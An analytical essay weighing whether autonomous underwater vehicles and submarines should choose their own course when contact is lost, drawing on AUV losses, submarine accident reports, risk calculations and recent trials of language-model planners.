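The University of Gothenburg's AUV Ran vanished in early 2024, during an expedition to Thwaites Glacier. Its last mission was under the Dotson Ice Shelf, not Thwaites, and the International Thwaites Glacier Collaboration quotes the project's leader, Anna Wåhlin, as saying that Ran was very likely still deep under the shelf. The collaboration dates the loss to the first weekend of February, while the university gives January.

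Ran's team programmed the vehicle's route in advance and had no continuous contact with it under the ice. On the last planned dive of the expedition, Ran did not appear at the meeting point, according to The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* (2024). The team searched with acoustic instruments, drones and a helicopter, but found nothing. Ran had already completed more than 40 missions, according to SciTechDaily. Without the vehicle, there is no log of what failed or whether the software tried to bring it back. The loss is therefore not evidence that either greater freedom to choose a course or a simpler emergency routine would have saved Ran.

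Ran was pre-programmed but also made some decisions itself, using information about its surroundings, according to University of Gothenburg's *Ran*. Its replacement, Ran II, is due in the winter of 2026/2027. University of Gothenburg's *Replacement for lost AUV Ran is on its way* says Ran II will have "more robust decision support for emergencies" and better navigation, and the manufacturer, Kongsberg, uses nearly the same words.

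SciTechDaily rephrased this as "stronger onboard decision-making capabilities", which is a larger claim. Decision support could mean software that selects a response during the dive, but it could also mean better fault diagnosis or a tool that helps people write emergency rules before launch. The university has not announced that Ran II will choose its own destination. Its wording could also describe a better list of prepared responses, which would be a reasonable first improvement given how little anyone knows about the loss of Ran.

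### Waiting for the link or leaving at once

Suppose that a healthy vehicle under ice loses its link unexpectedly. It can head home immediately or hold for a while in the hope that the link returns. The following numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on:

- If the vehicle returns by itself at once, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time.
- If it waits and the link comes back, the operator can help, and it succeeds 98 per cent of the time.
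- If it waits in vain and then returns by itself, it succeeds 85 per cent of the time, because it has less charge and a less certain position.

Let p be the probability that the link comes back during the wait. The chance of success after waiting is then:

0.98p + 0.85(1 − p) = 0.85 + 0.13p

Waiting is better if this exceeds 0.90, which means that p must be greater than 0.05 ÷ 0.13, or about 38 per cent. More generally:

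threshold = (return now − return later) ÷ (return with link − return later)

The top of the fraction is what the vehicle loses by waiting in vain, and the bottom is how much a restored link is worth by then. Fairly small changes in the assumptions move the threshold a long way:

| Return now | Return later | Return with link | Wait if the chance of contact exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 98% | 38% |
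| 90% | 88% | 98% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 98% | 56% |
| 95% | 90% | 98% | 63% |
| 65% | 60% | 98% | 13% |

A vehicle that navigates well should spend less time waiting for its operator, who can add little. Waiting is more worthwhile when the vehicle navigates poorly, even if the chance of contact, p, is fairly small. Under an ice shelf, p may be close to zero. Autosub3's ship was elsewhere for most of each mission, so waiting for a reply would have wasted battery charge.

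The calculation treats waiting as a single decision, but real software would repeat it every few minutes. Suppose that every ten minutes of waiting lowers the chance of a solo return by one percentage point. When that chance is 90 per cent, waiting another ten minutes is worthwhile if the link has at least an 11 per cent chance of returning in that time. When it has dropped to 80 per cent, a 5 per cent chance of contact is enough. Each wait makes a solo return less likely, and so makes the next wait easier to justify. In practice, the chance of contact also tends to fall as the silence goes on, since short outages have ended by then, but software that assumes a constant chance could wait until the vehicle had too little charge to leave.

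Setting a latest departure time prevents this. Suppose a vehicle is 20 kilometres from its ship, needs 5.6 hours to return, and has enough charge for eight hours of travel. If engineers require a one-hour reserve and circling uses as much power as travelling, the vehicle can wait for at most 1.4 hours. It should then leave, regardless of the estimated chance of contact.

"Success" in this example means only that the vehicle comes home. In a shipping lane, the calculation would also have to include the danger to other people, and trading that danger against the price of the vehicle is harder to justify.

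### How software can choose between the actions

The simplest method is a fixed abort, which gives the same response to every serious fault. Engineers can build it as a separate device that works even if the main computer has crashed, and they can test it thoroughly because it does only one thing. Few methods work better for a vehicle that stays in open water. Autosub2's loss shows the danger of relying on a fixed abort under an ice shelf, although nobody knows whether the vehicle aborted.

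A table of conditions and responses can account for where the vehicle is and what it is doing. King describes nupiri muka's missions as a series of fixed stages. The vehicle spirals down beneath the ship to its working depth, then circles until people send an acoustic command to proceed. If no command arrives, it eventually stops waiting for one and stands by for further instructions or recovery. Once it has set off towards the ice, any fault or out-of-range reading sends it back to where it circled. If it meets an obstacle, it first tries to pass above or below, and turns back if it cannot.

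Under this plan, the vehicle needs contact to start its mission but not to continue it. The operators also rehearse by sending the vehicle along the planned route and having it turn back just before the edge of the ice, so that they can correct most mistakes while a rescue is still possible. In early 2020, nupiri muka made six missions under sea ice near Thwaites Glacier, starting with distances of one kilometre and building up to 30.

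Like other rule-based software, such a table is easy to check before launch. A rule such as "return after any fault" works for a broken camera, but a vehicle with a faulty compass may return to the wrong place. The table is weakest when two conditions occur together. If the battery is low and the ice is unmapped, one rule may require the shortest route and another the way the vehicle came. Engineers can add a rule for each combination they think of, but ten faults make 45 pairs.

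The third method is a risk model that the software updates during the mission. The model combines sensor readings with estimates of how likely each fault is, then calculates the chance of success for each available action. It might start by assuming a 5 per cent chance that the navigation has a hidden fault. Suppose that a warning then appears, of a kind that occurs in 76 per cent of vehicles with the fault and in 4 per cent of healthy ones:

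chance of a fault = (0.05 × 0.76) ÷ (0.05 × 0.76 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 50%

If a solo return succeeds 93 per cent of the time with healthy navigation and 37 per cent of the time with the fault, the warning lowers the estimated overall chance of success from 90 per cent to 65 per cent. If waiting still lowers a solo return's chance of success by five percentage points, and an operator can still bring the vehicle home 98 per cent of the time, the threshold for waiting falls from 38 per cent to 13 per cent (last row of the table above). With a 25 per cent chance of contact, the vehicle should therefore leave at once if there has been no warning, but wait if there has. A fixed rule would not make this change unless somebody had anticipated that combination.

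Research on such models for vehicles under ice is at an early stage. *Towards an online risk model for autonomous marine systems (AMS)* (2022), from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, sets out criteria for judging them and uses an under-ice AUV as its example. It compares three established ways of finding hazards. Preliminary hazard analysis lists what could go wrong and how serious it would be. A procedural hazard and operability study examines possible departures from each step of a procedure. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular situation, even when every component is working as designed.

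The paper finds STPA the best basis of the three, largely because it handles interactions between software and other failures well. An analyst using it should find problems such as an abort to the surface under an ice shelf. The paper recommends the other two methods as supplements, partly because the role of human operators is changing. The comparison was theoretical, with no trial at sea.

*Online risk modeling of autonomous marine systems* (2023) applies STPA in a case study of operations under sea ice. Such a case study can be done without deploying a vehicle, so the title is not evidence that a vehicle has used the model to save itself under real ice.

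Finding the numbers for this calculation is harder than doing it. So few vehicles have failed under ice that most of the probabilities have to come from expert judgement, and a navigation fault can also corrupt the readings that the model uses to detect it. Until there is better evidence, engineers could restrict the model to actions that a table permits in the current surroundings. Under an ice shelf, the table would rule out surfacing, however favourable the model's estimate, unless the vehicle had independent evidence of open water overhead.

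## The argument for letting the machine choose the course

A table of permitted actions can stop a vehicle from surfacing under an ice shelf, but somebody still has to decide how much freedom the software gets among the actions that remain. The case for letting it choose the course has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In some emergencies, no person can direct the vehicle in time.
2. Doing nothing is also a choice, because a moving vehicle keeps moving and a stopped one drifts, rises or sinks.
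3. In those emergencies, a machine that picks its course does better than a fixed default, such as always surfacing or always returning.
4. People should therefore permit the machine to pick.

The conclusion also relies on the unstated assumption that people should permit whichever method gives the best results. Someone who thinks a person must always be responsible for where a vessel goes could accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion.

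### A submarine whose stern planes jam

Crewed submarines provide a clear example of an emergency that leaves almost no time. The stern planes are horizontal fins at the tail that tilt the boat up or down. If they jam in the dive position, they hold the bow down and the propeller drives the boat deeper. At 20 knots (10.3 metres per second) and 20 degrees nose down:

rate of descent = 10.3 × sin 20° ≈ 3.5 m/s

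The boat would descend about 105 metres during a 30-second delay. At that rate, a boat that started at 160 metres would reach a safe limit of 300 metres in 40 seconds. It would probably take less time, because jammed planes keep steepening the dive, and at 30 degrees the boat would descend more than five metres a second.

Crews of slower submarines had more time to react. *Submarine Maneuver Control* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1992) reports that very few submarines could exceed ten knots under water before the end of the Second World War, and that they normally travelled at two to six. Navies considered manual control adequate at those speeds. At four knots and a 20-degree down angle, a submarine descends only about 21 metres during a 30-second delay.

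To recover, the crew have to slow the boat and bring its bow up:

1. They put the propeller into full reverse. This slows the descent and drives water over the jammed planes in the opposite direction, which pushes the stern down.
2. They blow the forward ballast tanks to lift the bow.
3. They blow the after tanks, so that the boat stays on the surface once it gets there.

These steps come from an informal source, a Usenet post archived at Yarchive, and according to the post they vary slightly between classes of submarine. The Naval Institute's article also describes blowing tanks and reversing as the way to regain control. Planes at the bow can help if enough water flows over them, but planes on the sail (the tower on top of the hull) do very little at high speed.

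Public sources on automation mostly cover ordinary depth control. In *An Adaptive Depth Control System for High Speed Submarines*, Williamson (1961) designed an automatic controller that limited the angles of the stern planes and the hull. Such limits could stop the controller from ordering too steep a dive, but they wouldn't free a jammed plane. The Naval Submarine League's *The Submarine Stability Problem* mentions experiments with an automatic control system on USS *Los Angeles* in early 1977. No official public document seems to list which recovery steps a modern naval submarine performs automatically. For small submersibles, however, the Iranian Classification Society's rules require the tanks to blow automatically if the boat goes below its maximum depth.

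The power to recover a submarine from a dive is much narrower than the power to choose its destination. The software needs the boat's depth, angle, speed and plane positions, all of which it can measure on board, and its only aim is to stop the descent. Once the boat surfaces, the crew can decide where to go or radio for instructions.

A sceptic could therefore accept the example but deny that it supports the conclusion. The need for quick corrections, like the slow acoustic link, is a weak reason to let software choose the destination. Even the corrections are less urgent for a small vehicle travelling at one metre per second, which descends only about ten metres in half a minute at the same angle.

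The best reply is that having time does not help if nobody can be reached. A vehicle with a failing battery under an ice shelf may have hours left and no link. A submarine whose controlling ship has sunk may have days. The operator could have left instructions, but only for cases that somebody foresaw. For some choices of destination, then, no person can direct the vehicle in time, usually because contact is lost rather than because the decision is urgent.

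### What happens to a vehicle that does nothing

A submarine that stops may sink. After USS *Connecticut* struck an underwater mountain on 2 October 2021, it rose steeply to the surface. According to Cavanaugh (2021), in *Command Investigation of the Apparent Striking of a Submerged Object*, the crew tried to lighten the boat by pumping out water, but the system failed to move it. Four minutes after the boat surfaced, its speed had dropped to about zero and it began to sink. A minute later it was 74 feet (23 metres) down and still sinking, so the captain ordered an emergency blow.

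Most long-range research vehicles float up when their motors stop. If one comes to rest against pack ice that is drifting at 0.1 metres per second, the ice carries it 8.6 kilometres a day. A vehicle that stops under an ice shelf is probably beyond rescue, as Autosub2 was.

Floating up in open water can endanger other people. In February 2001 the American submarine USS *Greeneville* was demonstrating an emergency ascent to visitors when it hit the *Ehime Maru*, a Japanese fishing and training vessel. According to MAIB's summary, the US investigators concluded that the crew had rushed their safety procedures and had not adequately analysed the ships nearby. A vehicle that floats up because its motors have failed may make no such checks.

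The one real advantage of inaction is that searchers know where to look. When a software bug made Autosub1 circle in the North Sea, the people on its ship found it easily. If a vehicle with enough charge for 20 kilometres picks a destination nobody else knows, the search area is a circle of more than 1,250 square kilometres, which is a lot to cover with one ship in a few days.

Engineers can keep much of this advantage by restricting the software to places the operator has named, or by having the vehicle send its plan before it leaves if any part of the link still works. They can also count the difficulty of a search against each option. Inaction has consequences, so nobody can assume a passive default is safe, but this does not show that software would choose well. A simple rule to return home is also an active response, and it needs no choice by the software.

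### The trawler that sounded like a merchant ship

The claim is that a machine does better than a fixed default, so accidents under human command are only indirect evidence about it. They are still useful because people write the defaults with the same charts and assumptions they use to steer, and because accident reports show what a good choice of course depends on. In the three accidents below, a full crew was on board and directing the submarine.

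In April 2015, a Royal Navy submarine caught the gear of the trawler *Karen* while heading south through the Irish Sea at 10 knots, too deep to use its periscope. Its sonar operators had detected *Karen* nine minutes earlier using passive sonar, which only listens and gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. The same series of directions can come from a slow vessel nearby or a faster one further away.

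The operators heard no trawling noise, so the command team took *Karen* for a small merchant ship. They assumed it was moving at a merchant ship's speed, when it was trawling at 2.8 knots, and so placed it too far away. They also saw no danger in passing close to a merchant ship, because the submarine was deep enough to go under any hull, but a trawler's cables and net reach down to the seabed.

Information available ashore would have cast doubt on the label. In the half hour before the collision, radio receivers picked up identification signals from 40 fishing vessels, seven ferries or merchant ships, and one research vessel in the area. A deep submarine can't receive these signals, but its headquarters could have sent regular updates. Traffic had been similar at the same time on the two previous days.

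Software that had those numbers could have made better use of the silence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the sonar picks up trawling noise from half of the fishing vessels. The other 20 fishing vessels and the eight other ships would then sound alike:

chance that a contact without trawling noise is a fishing vessel = 20 ÷ (20 + 8) ≈ 71%

Even if the sonar picked up nine fishing vessels in ten, the figure would be a third, far too high to ignore.

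Software also doesn't tire, and MAIB thought it highly likely that the sonar operators and command team were overloaded. But when several vessels lie in the same direction, the loudest can hide the others, and software can't classify a sound it doesn't receive. Navy training had probably led the operators to expect noise from every trawler, and engineers who shared that belief could have built it into the software. The submarine's equipment recorded the accident, but the crew attributed the noise to a loose tile. About three hours later, they learned from a message from shore that a trawler had reported being dragged.

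According to the investigators, obeying an existing rule would have prevented the collision. Royal Navy guidance required a submarine to stay at least 4,000 yards (3.7 kilometres) from anything that might be a fishing vessel, and to return to periscope depth if it could not. There were 61 fishing vessels in the area, including some that the identification signals had missed, so a submarine could not have crossed it deep without breaking the rule.

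This case counts against the claim that choosing beats a fixed default, because the captain used his judgement and a fixed rule would have done better. But the rule would only have made the submarine slow down and come up. MAIB also suggests another route, or a crossing at night, when fewer vessels would have been fishing. Replanning software with the traffic data might have found one of these alternatives. The investigators thought the submarine's own planners should have found one before it sailed.

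### USS San Francisco and the chart nobody checked

On 8 January 2005 the American submarine USS *San Francisco* hit an underwater mountain about 360 miles south-east of Guam. The collision killed one of its 137 crew and injured 97 others, according to Star-Bulletin's *Sub had charts to avoid crash, Navy concludes* (2005). In an investigation report quoted by MarineLink (2005), the Navy found that the boat had been travelling at maximum speed at a depth of 525 feet (160 metres), and blamed its leaders and watch teams for an unsafe voyage plan.

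The mountain was not on the chart they were using, E2202. Other charts on board, including 81023, showed a patch of discoloured water, which can indicate a shallow hazard. The Seventh Fleet commander placed the patch 2.0 to 2.8 nautical miles from the point of impact in his comments on the investigation, which are reproduced in Off the Deck's blog post *Blame shared for the USS San Francisco submarine disaster* (2005).

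Software could have compared every chart on board in seconds, but only if somebody had loaded them. *Navy Faults navigational procedures In crash Of Sub* (2005), a reposted newspaper article that relied on unnamed Navy sources, reported at least five notices to mariners about muddy water nearby. Nobody had added them to the charts the crew were using. Off the Deck quotes the investigation as concluding that, if E2202 had shown the hazard, it would have influenced the shore staff who planned the route. A default instruction to follow the approved route would therefore have repeated the omission.

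Even with the right chart, the result would have depended on how far the software kept the submarine from the hazard. The discoloured water was 2.5 nautical miles south of the planned track, so a two-mile exclusion zone around it would not have blocked the track. The blogger, a former navigator, thought three miles from a potential hazard was a pretty safe distance, especially as the routing office had said the route had been used before.

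The Seventh Fleet commander found it difficult to conclude for certain that the crew could have avoided the mountain, but he was sure that proper procedures would have made them more cautious and the impact at least less severe. Software with chart 81023 would likewise have had a reason to slow down, but it could not have planned a route around a mountain that was on no chart.

### USS Connecticut and the software already on board

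The mountain that *Connecticut* hit 16 years later was also uncharted. The route ran through both surveyed and unsurveyed water, and the submarine's electronic chart system could have warned the crew by shading the areas that nobody had surveyed. The captain and the navigator did not know about this feature, and the assistant navigator knew but did not use it.

The crew had entered the course as a temporary route, which does not get all of the system's safety checks. They had also failed to mark at least ten charted hazards properly. About two hours before the grounding, the assistant navigator told a sailor to remove an exclusion zone around one of these hazards. Later, the depth readings did not match the chart and the seabed began to rise quickly. The officer in charge was concerned but did not consider slowing down. The grounding injured 11 people.

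Even without data on the mountain, software with control of the course could have avoided the unsurveyed areas or slowed down when the readings stopped matching. Cavanaugh recommends much of this as an aid to the crew, with automatic warnings near poorly charted water and default exclusion zones. Operators could remove the zones, so the safeguard would still depend on nobody repeating the assistant navigator's order.

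Other software on the same boat, however, gave a misleading depth. According to Cavanaugh, the depth sounder's digital display showed a large and stable depth beneath the keel, with no alarm, while its trace showed the seabed rising rapidly. The displayed depth would not have caused software that relied on it to turn or slow down. The submarine's inertial position was also 1,200 yards (1.1 kilometres) from its first satellite fix after the impact, so a route near a charted hazard would have needed a generous margin.

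In all three accidents, software could have had information that the crew overlooked, if somebody had loaded it, transmitted it or connected the right sensor. But accident reports are a biased sample, because investigators don't write them about voyages on which a navigator spotted an error and changed course. The reports therefore can't show whether software would make fewer mistakes than people overall. They are better evidence for software that checks a person's course than for software that replaces it.

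### How accurate the software has to be

A more direct argument for letting the software choose is that it can never do worse than the default on average, provided the default is one of its options and its estimates are correct. Under those conditions, it departs from the default only when another action is better. In the earlier comparison of waiting with returning, for example, the better action depends on the quality of the navigation and the chance of contact.

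Real estimates contain errors, and the software may abandon a good default for something worse. Suppose that a vehicle under ice gets home 85 per cent of the time by following its default. In some situations, heading for a different opening would raise its chance of survival to 95 per cent, but in the rest it would lower it to 60 per cent. The software has to work out which kind of situation it is in. Let s be the share of situations in which the other opening is better, and q the probability that the software judges the situation correctly. Choosing beats the default on average if:

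10 × s × q > 25 × (1 − s) × (1 − q)

The left side is the average gain, in percentage points, from changing course when it helps, and the right side is the average loss when it hurts.

| Share of situations in which the other opening is better | Accuracy the software needs |
|---|---|
| 5% | 98% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 50% | 71% |

If the default is nearly always right, the software must be extremely accurate to improve on it. If the default is usually wrong, engineers should first replace it. Suppose the default sends the vehicle to one opening, but another is better 80 per cent of the time. A fixed rule to go to the other opening would beat the old default, and the software would have to judge correctly about 62 per cent of the time to beat the new rule. If a vehicle surfaces under an ice shelf, its engineers chose a bad default, but that alone does not mean the vehicle should choose for itself.

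Defenders of machine choice can reply that no list of defaults covers every situation. A vehicle might be 20 kilometres from its ship with enough charge for only 12. Returning is certain to fail, so heading for an opening eight kilometres away is better, even if reaching it is quite uncertain. Engineers could write a rule for that case, but not for every combination of damage, charge and position.

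### How far the conclusion survives

The argument is strongest for automatic recovery from a dive, because delay is dangerous and the software can measure nearly everything it needs. It also gives some support to software that slows a submarine when the soundings stop matching the chart, or brings it to periscope depth when it cannot keep clear of fishing vessels. Even those actions need checks for traffic above, as the *Greeneville* collision shows.

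The argument supports letting the vehicle choose a destination only when it cannot reach anyone in time, the prepared responses are all poor, and it has enough information to distinguish a good alternative from a bad one. A vehicle whose ship has sunk may meet these conditions if it carries a list of other places where people could recover it. A vehicle with a suspected compass fault probably does not, because the fault would affect its estimate of every route.

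People also have to give permission before the voyage, without knowing which emergency will occur. The software's engineers therefore need to show in advance that it does better across the range of emergencies the vehicle could meet. Showing that it would have done better in a particular accident that investigators have since explained isn't enough. So far, very few sea trials have tested the software across that range.

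## The argument against letting the machine choose the course

The shortage of sea trials is a reason to delay permission, but more trials could end that shortage. Five other objections to letting the machine choose the course would remain. They are independent, so a reader can reject one and still accept the rest.

### When one fault breaks the link and the depth gauge

Software chooses a route from sensor readings, and whatever caused the emergency that made the operator disengage may have damaged the sensors too. Engineers call a fault that disables several things at once a common-cause fault. With damaged sensors, the software may choose badly just when it has to steer without an operator.

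In one hypothetical case, a vehicle under ice carries its acoustic modem and depth gauge in the same watertight pod. The gauge compares the pressure of the sea with the pressure of the air in the pod. A seal leaks slowly until water fills half the pod. The water shorts out the modem, so the operator loses contact. It also squeezes the air into half the space, which doubles its pressure. The increase equals the pressure of about ten metres of sea water, so the gauge now reads too shallow by that amount.

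The software has two ways out. One is 14 kilometres long, through deep water. The other is only eight kilometres, but it passes between ice that hangs 40 metres down and a rock ridge whose top is 60 metres below the surface. The vehicle needs eight metres of clearance above and below, so the software plans to pass at 50 metres:

clearance over the ridge, by the gauge: 60 − 50 = 10 m

actual clearance: 60 − (50 + 10) = 0 m

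The software could choose a shorter route to save charge and steer the submarine into a ridge because the depth it used was wrong, even though its calculation was correct. The same error would do no harm on the longer route.

A second gauge in the same pod would help less than it might seem, because some faults would affect both gauges. Suppose that each gauge fails on one dive in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on one dive in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that affects both gauges, they fail together on about one dive in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot had the same weakness when it compared two positions that came from one compass.

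Defenders of machine choice can answer with independent sensors and a simple backup controller. The vehicle's Doppler velocity log (DVL) can also measure its height above the seabed. Suppose the chart gives 120 metres of water and the depth gauge reads 50, so the height should be 70 metres, but the DVL shows 60. A separate controller could rule out all narrow routes whenever the two heights differ by more than five metres, without having to work out whether the gauge, the DVL or the chart was wrong.

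Recent work on replanning has focused on a different kind of check. In *LASSA Architecture-Based Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control of Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) sent a 45-kilogram vehicle across a lake without its lower rudder. It could not follow its planned turn, which had a four-metre radius. After five readings in a row showed the vehicle more than three metres off track, a large language model proposed increasing the radius to 12 metres and halving the speed, and the vehicle completed its mission.

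Before the vehicle carried out the new plan, a conventional program checked that the route stayed inside the lake's boundary, the speed was within limits and the damaged vehicle could make the turn. None of these checks tests whether the position reading is right. If the model's proposals keep failing, the vehicle slows down and holds its last valid heading, which under ice could take it toward the ridge.

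The trial shows that a language model can plan around a broken rudder while the sensors still work. The vehicle stayed within 30 centimetres of the surface and had GPS throughout. The team also simulated a fault in the Doppler velocity log (DVL) and reports that the system handled it, but a simulation tests only the errors its designers included.

Common-cause faults also affect fixed defaults. A rule to return over the ridge at 50 metres would have led to the same collision. Letting the submarine choose its course increases the risk mainly because a planner designed to save charge will tend to pick routes with little clearance, where small errors are most dangerous. Engineers can counter this by requiring wider clearances when the operator is disengaged.

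### Emergencies nobody wrote down

An operating envelope is the set of stated conditions, such as depth, speed and position uncertainty, under which engineers permit a behaviour. Software can check those conditions, but if the engineers left out an important one, every reading can be in range while the submarine is in a situation they never considered.

A one-tonne vehicle that neither sinks nor floats in sea water becomes about 26 kilograms too heavy when it enters a layer of fresh water near a melting glacier, because fresh water is about 2.6 per cent less dense. It can then hold its depth only by travelling with its nose up, which drains the battery faster. If the operating envelope does not include salinity, the software may choose an opening in the ice that the vehicle no longer has enough charge to reach.

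Language models can make a similar mistake about the vehicle itself. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether a simulated vehicle could map a structure and then test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect the structure from corrosion. The vehicle could do only the mapping, because it had no manipulator arm. Each model answered five times with a list of each task's requirements and five times without it.

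| Model | Correct with the list | Correct without the list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Llama3 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Without the list, each model sometimes answered that the whole mission was possible. Even when a model correctly answered that the vehicle could do only part of the mission, it named the wrong missing component. The list helped here, but it made Llama3 and Qwen2.5 less accurate about a vehicle that had everything it needed. GPT-OSS's perfect score came from only five attempts, so its true success rate could be as low as 48 per cent. The list also depends on someone knowing what to include.

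Software can sometimes respond safely to things it does not recognise. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a ferry designed to stop, hold its position and alert an operator on shore when it meets an unexpected floating log. The ferry only has to detect that something is in the way, and the operator works out what it is. But a submarine whose operator has disengaged has nobody to alert, and it may not be able to stop safely.

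A submarine can still compare expected readings with actual ones. In the meltwater example, the software could detect that the vehicle was travelling nose-up and using charge too fast, and recalculate its range without identifying the cause. This method catches only surprises that show up in a measurement. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) instead uses vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together, to identify hazards for a surface vessel. Such a model would have much less information under water, where a vehicle often has only sonar to sense its surroundings.

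The same engineers wrote the fixed default and the software that would choose a course, so a situation they didn't foresee can make either one fail. The objection to letting the submarine choose is therefore most persuasive where the default is nearly harmless, as surfacing usually is in the open ocean. Choosing a new destination there adds ways to fail and brings little benefit.

### Searchers and other vessels

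People searching for a silent vehicle start from its last known position. If it may have gone in any direction, it could be anywhere within a circle whose radius is its speed multiplied by the time since contact. At one metre per second for six hours:

radius = 1 m/s × 21,600 s = 21.6 km

area = π × 21.6² ≈ 1,470 km²

Doubling the time quadruples the area. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the vehicle stops at the end of that time, and that one ship searches at 18 kilometres an hour (about 10 knots) and can hear the vehicle's beacon up to two kilometres away on either side. The ship therefore covers 72 square kilometres an hour.

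| Time since contact | Radius | Area | Time to search it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 km | 41 km² | 34 minutes |
| 6 hours | 21.6 km | 1,470 km² | 20 hours |
| 12 hours | 43.2 km | 5,860 km² | 3.4 days |
| 24 hours | 86.4 km | 23,450 km² | 13.6 days |

If the vehicle keeps moving, the circle keeps growing. After about 53 minutes, it grows faster than the ship can search it, and the ship can't catch up until the vehicle stops or its battery runs out.

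If the vehicle only drifts for six hours in a current of 0.1 metres per second, it will be somewhere within a circle of about 15 square kilometres, which the ship could search in 12 minutes.

Most of this difference disappears if the searchers know the route in advance. If the vehicle follows a known straight line and its dead reckoning may be wrong by up to 10 per cent of the distance travelled, after 21.6 kilometres it could be up to about 2.2 kilometres to either side of the line. The search area is then a long triangle of about 47 square kilometres, which takes about 40 minutes to cover. A vehicle with a dead link cannot announce its route, but its operators can file several routes before launch and restrict the software to those. Three such routes would take about two hours to search.

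Filing a route does less for other people at sea. A coastguard can warn ships within reach, but a fishing crew may never hear the warning. The danger also depends on the vehicle's size. A one-tonne research vehicle moving at one metre per second has 500 joules of kinetic energy, several times as much as a brisk walker. A 50-tonne submarine at three metres per second has 225,000 joules, about as much as a 1.5-tonne car at 62 kilometres an hour.

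Limiting where the software may take control protects other people more directly. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), a blog post quoting Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a US test of uncrewed surface boats in June 2025. Support vessels towed the boats out of a California harbour with their engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off, to be enabled only well out to sea. A submarine could similarly carry a map of areas where it may not choose its own route. Because the submarine could misjudge its position, the boundaries would need a margin for navigation error.

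### Orders that software takes too literally

Orders always leave something out. A human helmsman fills in the rest with common sense, but software may fill it in differently, and a disengaged operator cannot correct the result.

Suppose the operator's standing order is to stay at least 100 metres from every vessel. The software plans a route 120 metres beneath a trawler and takes the vehicle into the net. It has obeyed the order, because the vehicle never came within 100 metres of the hull. The operator also meant it to avoid anything attached to a vessel, but did not write that.

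Oliver Thompson, director of engineering at the software company MarineAI, warns that a system can technically fulfil a request and still produce a result its operator did not anticipate. He calls this the "genie problem" in *Autonomy as a capability multiplier*, a 2026 article from the Royal Institution of Naval Architects. He wants the software to propose options while people keep the authority to act.

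However, Thompson accepts some autonomous action in navigation and collision avoidance, which he regards as fairly bounded problems, and he lists routing among the tasks a trusted system might carry out itself. He wants closer human supervision of mission management, which includes the choice of goal. His company sells autonomy software for vessels, so he has a commercial reason to favour some autonomy, but also first-hand knowledge of how it goes wrong.

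Simple software can follow orders too literally as well. The glider SG522 followed its pilot's settings exactly when it surfaced on one set of dives and called on the other. A language model adds another problem because it must interpret an order before anything can carry it out. Buchholz and Carlucho (2026) point out in *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* that such models cannot determine how long a command should run or whether it will make the vehicle drift into an obstacle. In their system, the language model chooses the action, and a second neural network, which predicts the vehicle's motion, calculates how long it should last.

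No submarine in service is publicly known to let a general-purpose language model choose its course. The vehicle in the lake trial came close, but its model ran on a computer on shore and was connected to the vehicle by a mobile network, so a submerged vehicle could not have used it. Chen and colleagues plan to move the model on board. In *Optimizing Reactor Plant Maintenance*, US Navy lieutenants Greenbaum and Freschi propose putting small language models on warships to help technicians diagnose faulty machinery rather than to steer.

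Researchers disagree about whether steering should come next. Chen and colleagues argue that a vehicle without a communications link needs something that can reason about faults nobody listed, because the number of rules multiplies with each new combination of faults. In *A Layered View of LLM Support in Underwater Robotics*, Celi, Zacchini and Ferri (2026) of NATO's maritime research centre consider current language models unsuitable for direct control or for carrying out missions. They would let a model compare possible new plans if validated planning software and a person make the final decision.

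Their paper is a short opinion piece based on experience at sea, without an experiment. But the lake trial does not refute their argument, because its checks would stop a route the vehicle could not follow but not an easy route to a place where nobody wanted it to go.

Two precautions would help any kind of planner. The first is to write orders in terms that software can check. Researchers at the University of York's *Semantics for Verifiable Maritime Autonomy (Seamantics)* project are developing a shared vocabulary for this, to be used by operators and by surface and underwater vessels. The second is to preview the emergency plans before launch. Operators could run their orders through a simulator with a few hundred different faults, positions and battery levels, and check the resulting routes. They would probably notice a route that runs through a trawl. Because a preview covers only the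 simulated cases, the software also needs firm limits on depth, area and distance that it cannot override, however it interprets an order.

### Operators who get out of practice

The remaining objection concerns people. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft:

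1. Designers automate what they can, and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
2. People are bad at watching. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened.
3. Manual skill fades without use. So does knowledge of how the system behaves, which people learn by controlling it.
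4. An operator also needs a current picture of what the system is doing. Some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.
5. At the moment of takeover, something has usually gone wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual and has less.

She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

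*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* found evidence for the third step. Navigators on the Norwegian ferry *Korsvika* lost skill quickly once automation did much of the steering. Regular manual practice appeared to help, even in conditions that the automation handled well.

Takeover experiments give less alarming results about attention. *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* reports a simulator study with 32 participants, some navigators and others experienced video gamers. They monitored one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes without steering, then had to intervene twice, once when the automation gave them control and once when they had to detect the problem themselves. The critical period lasted 20 or 60 seconds, and some participants had decision-support software.

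Longer monitoring affected people's boredom but had only minor effects on their performance. Neither navigators nor gamers did better overall. If the groups in each comparison were equal in size, each had 16 people, so the study could have missed a modest effect. Thirty minutes is also about when Bainbridge expected attention to start failing, and submarine operators may have to monitor a voyage for days.

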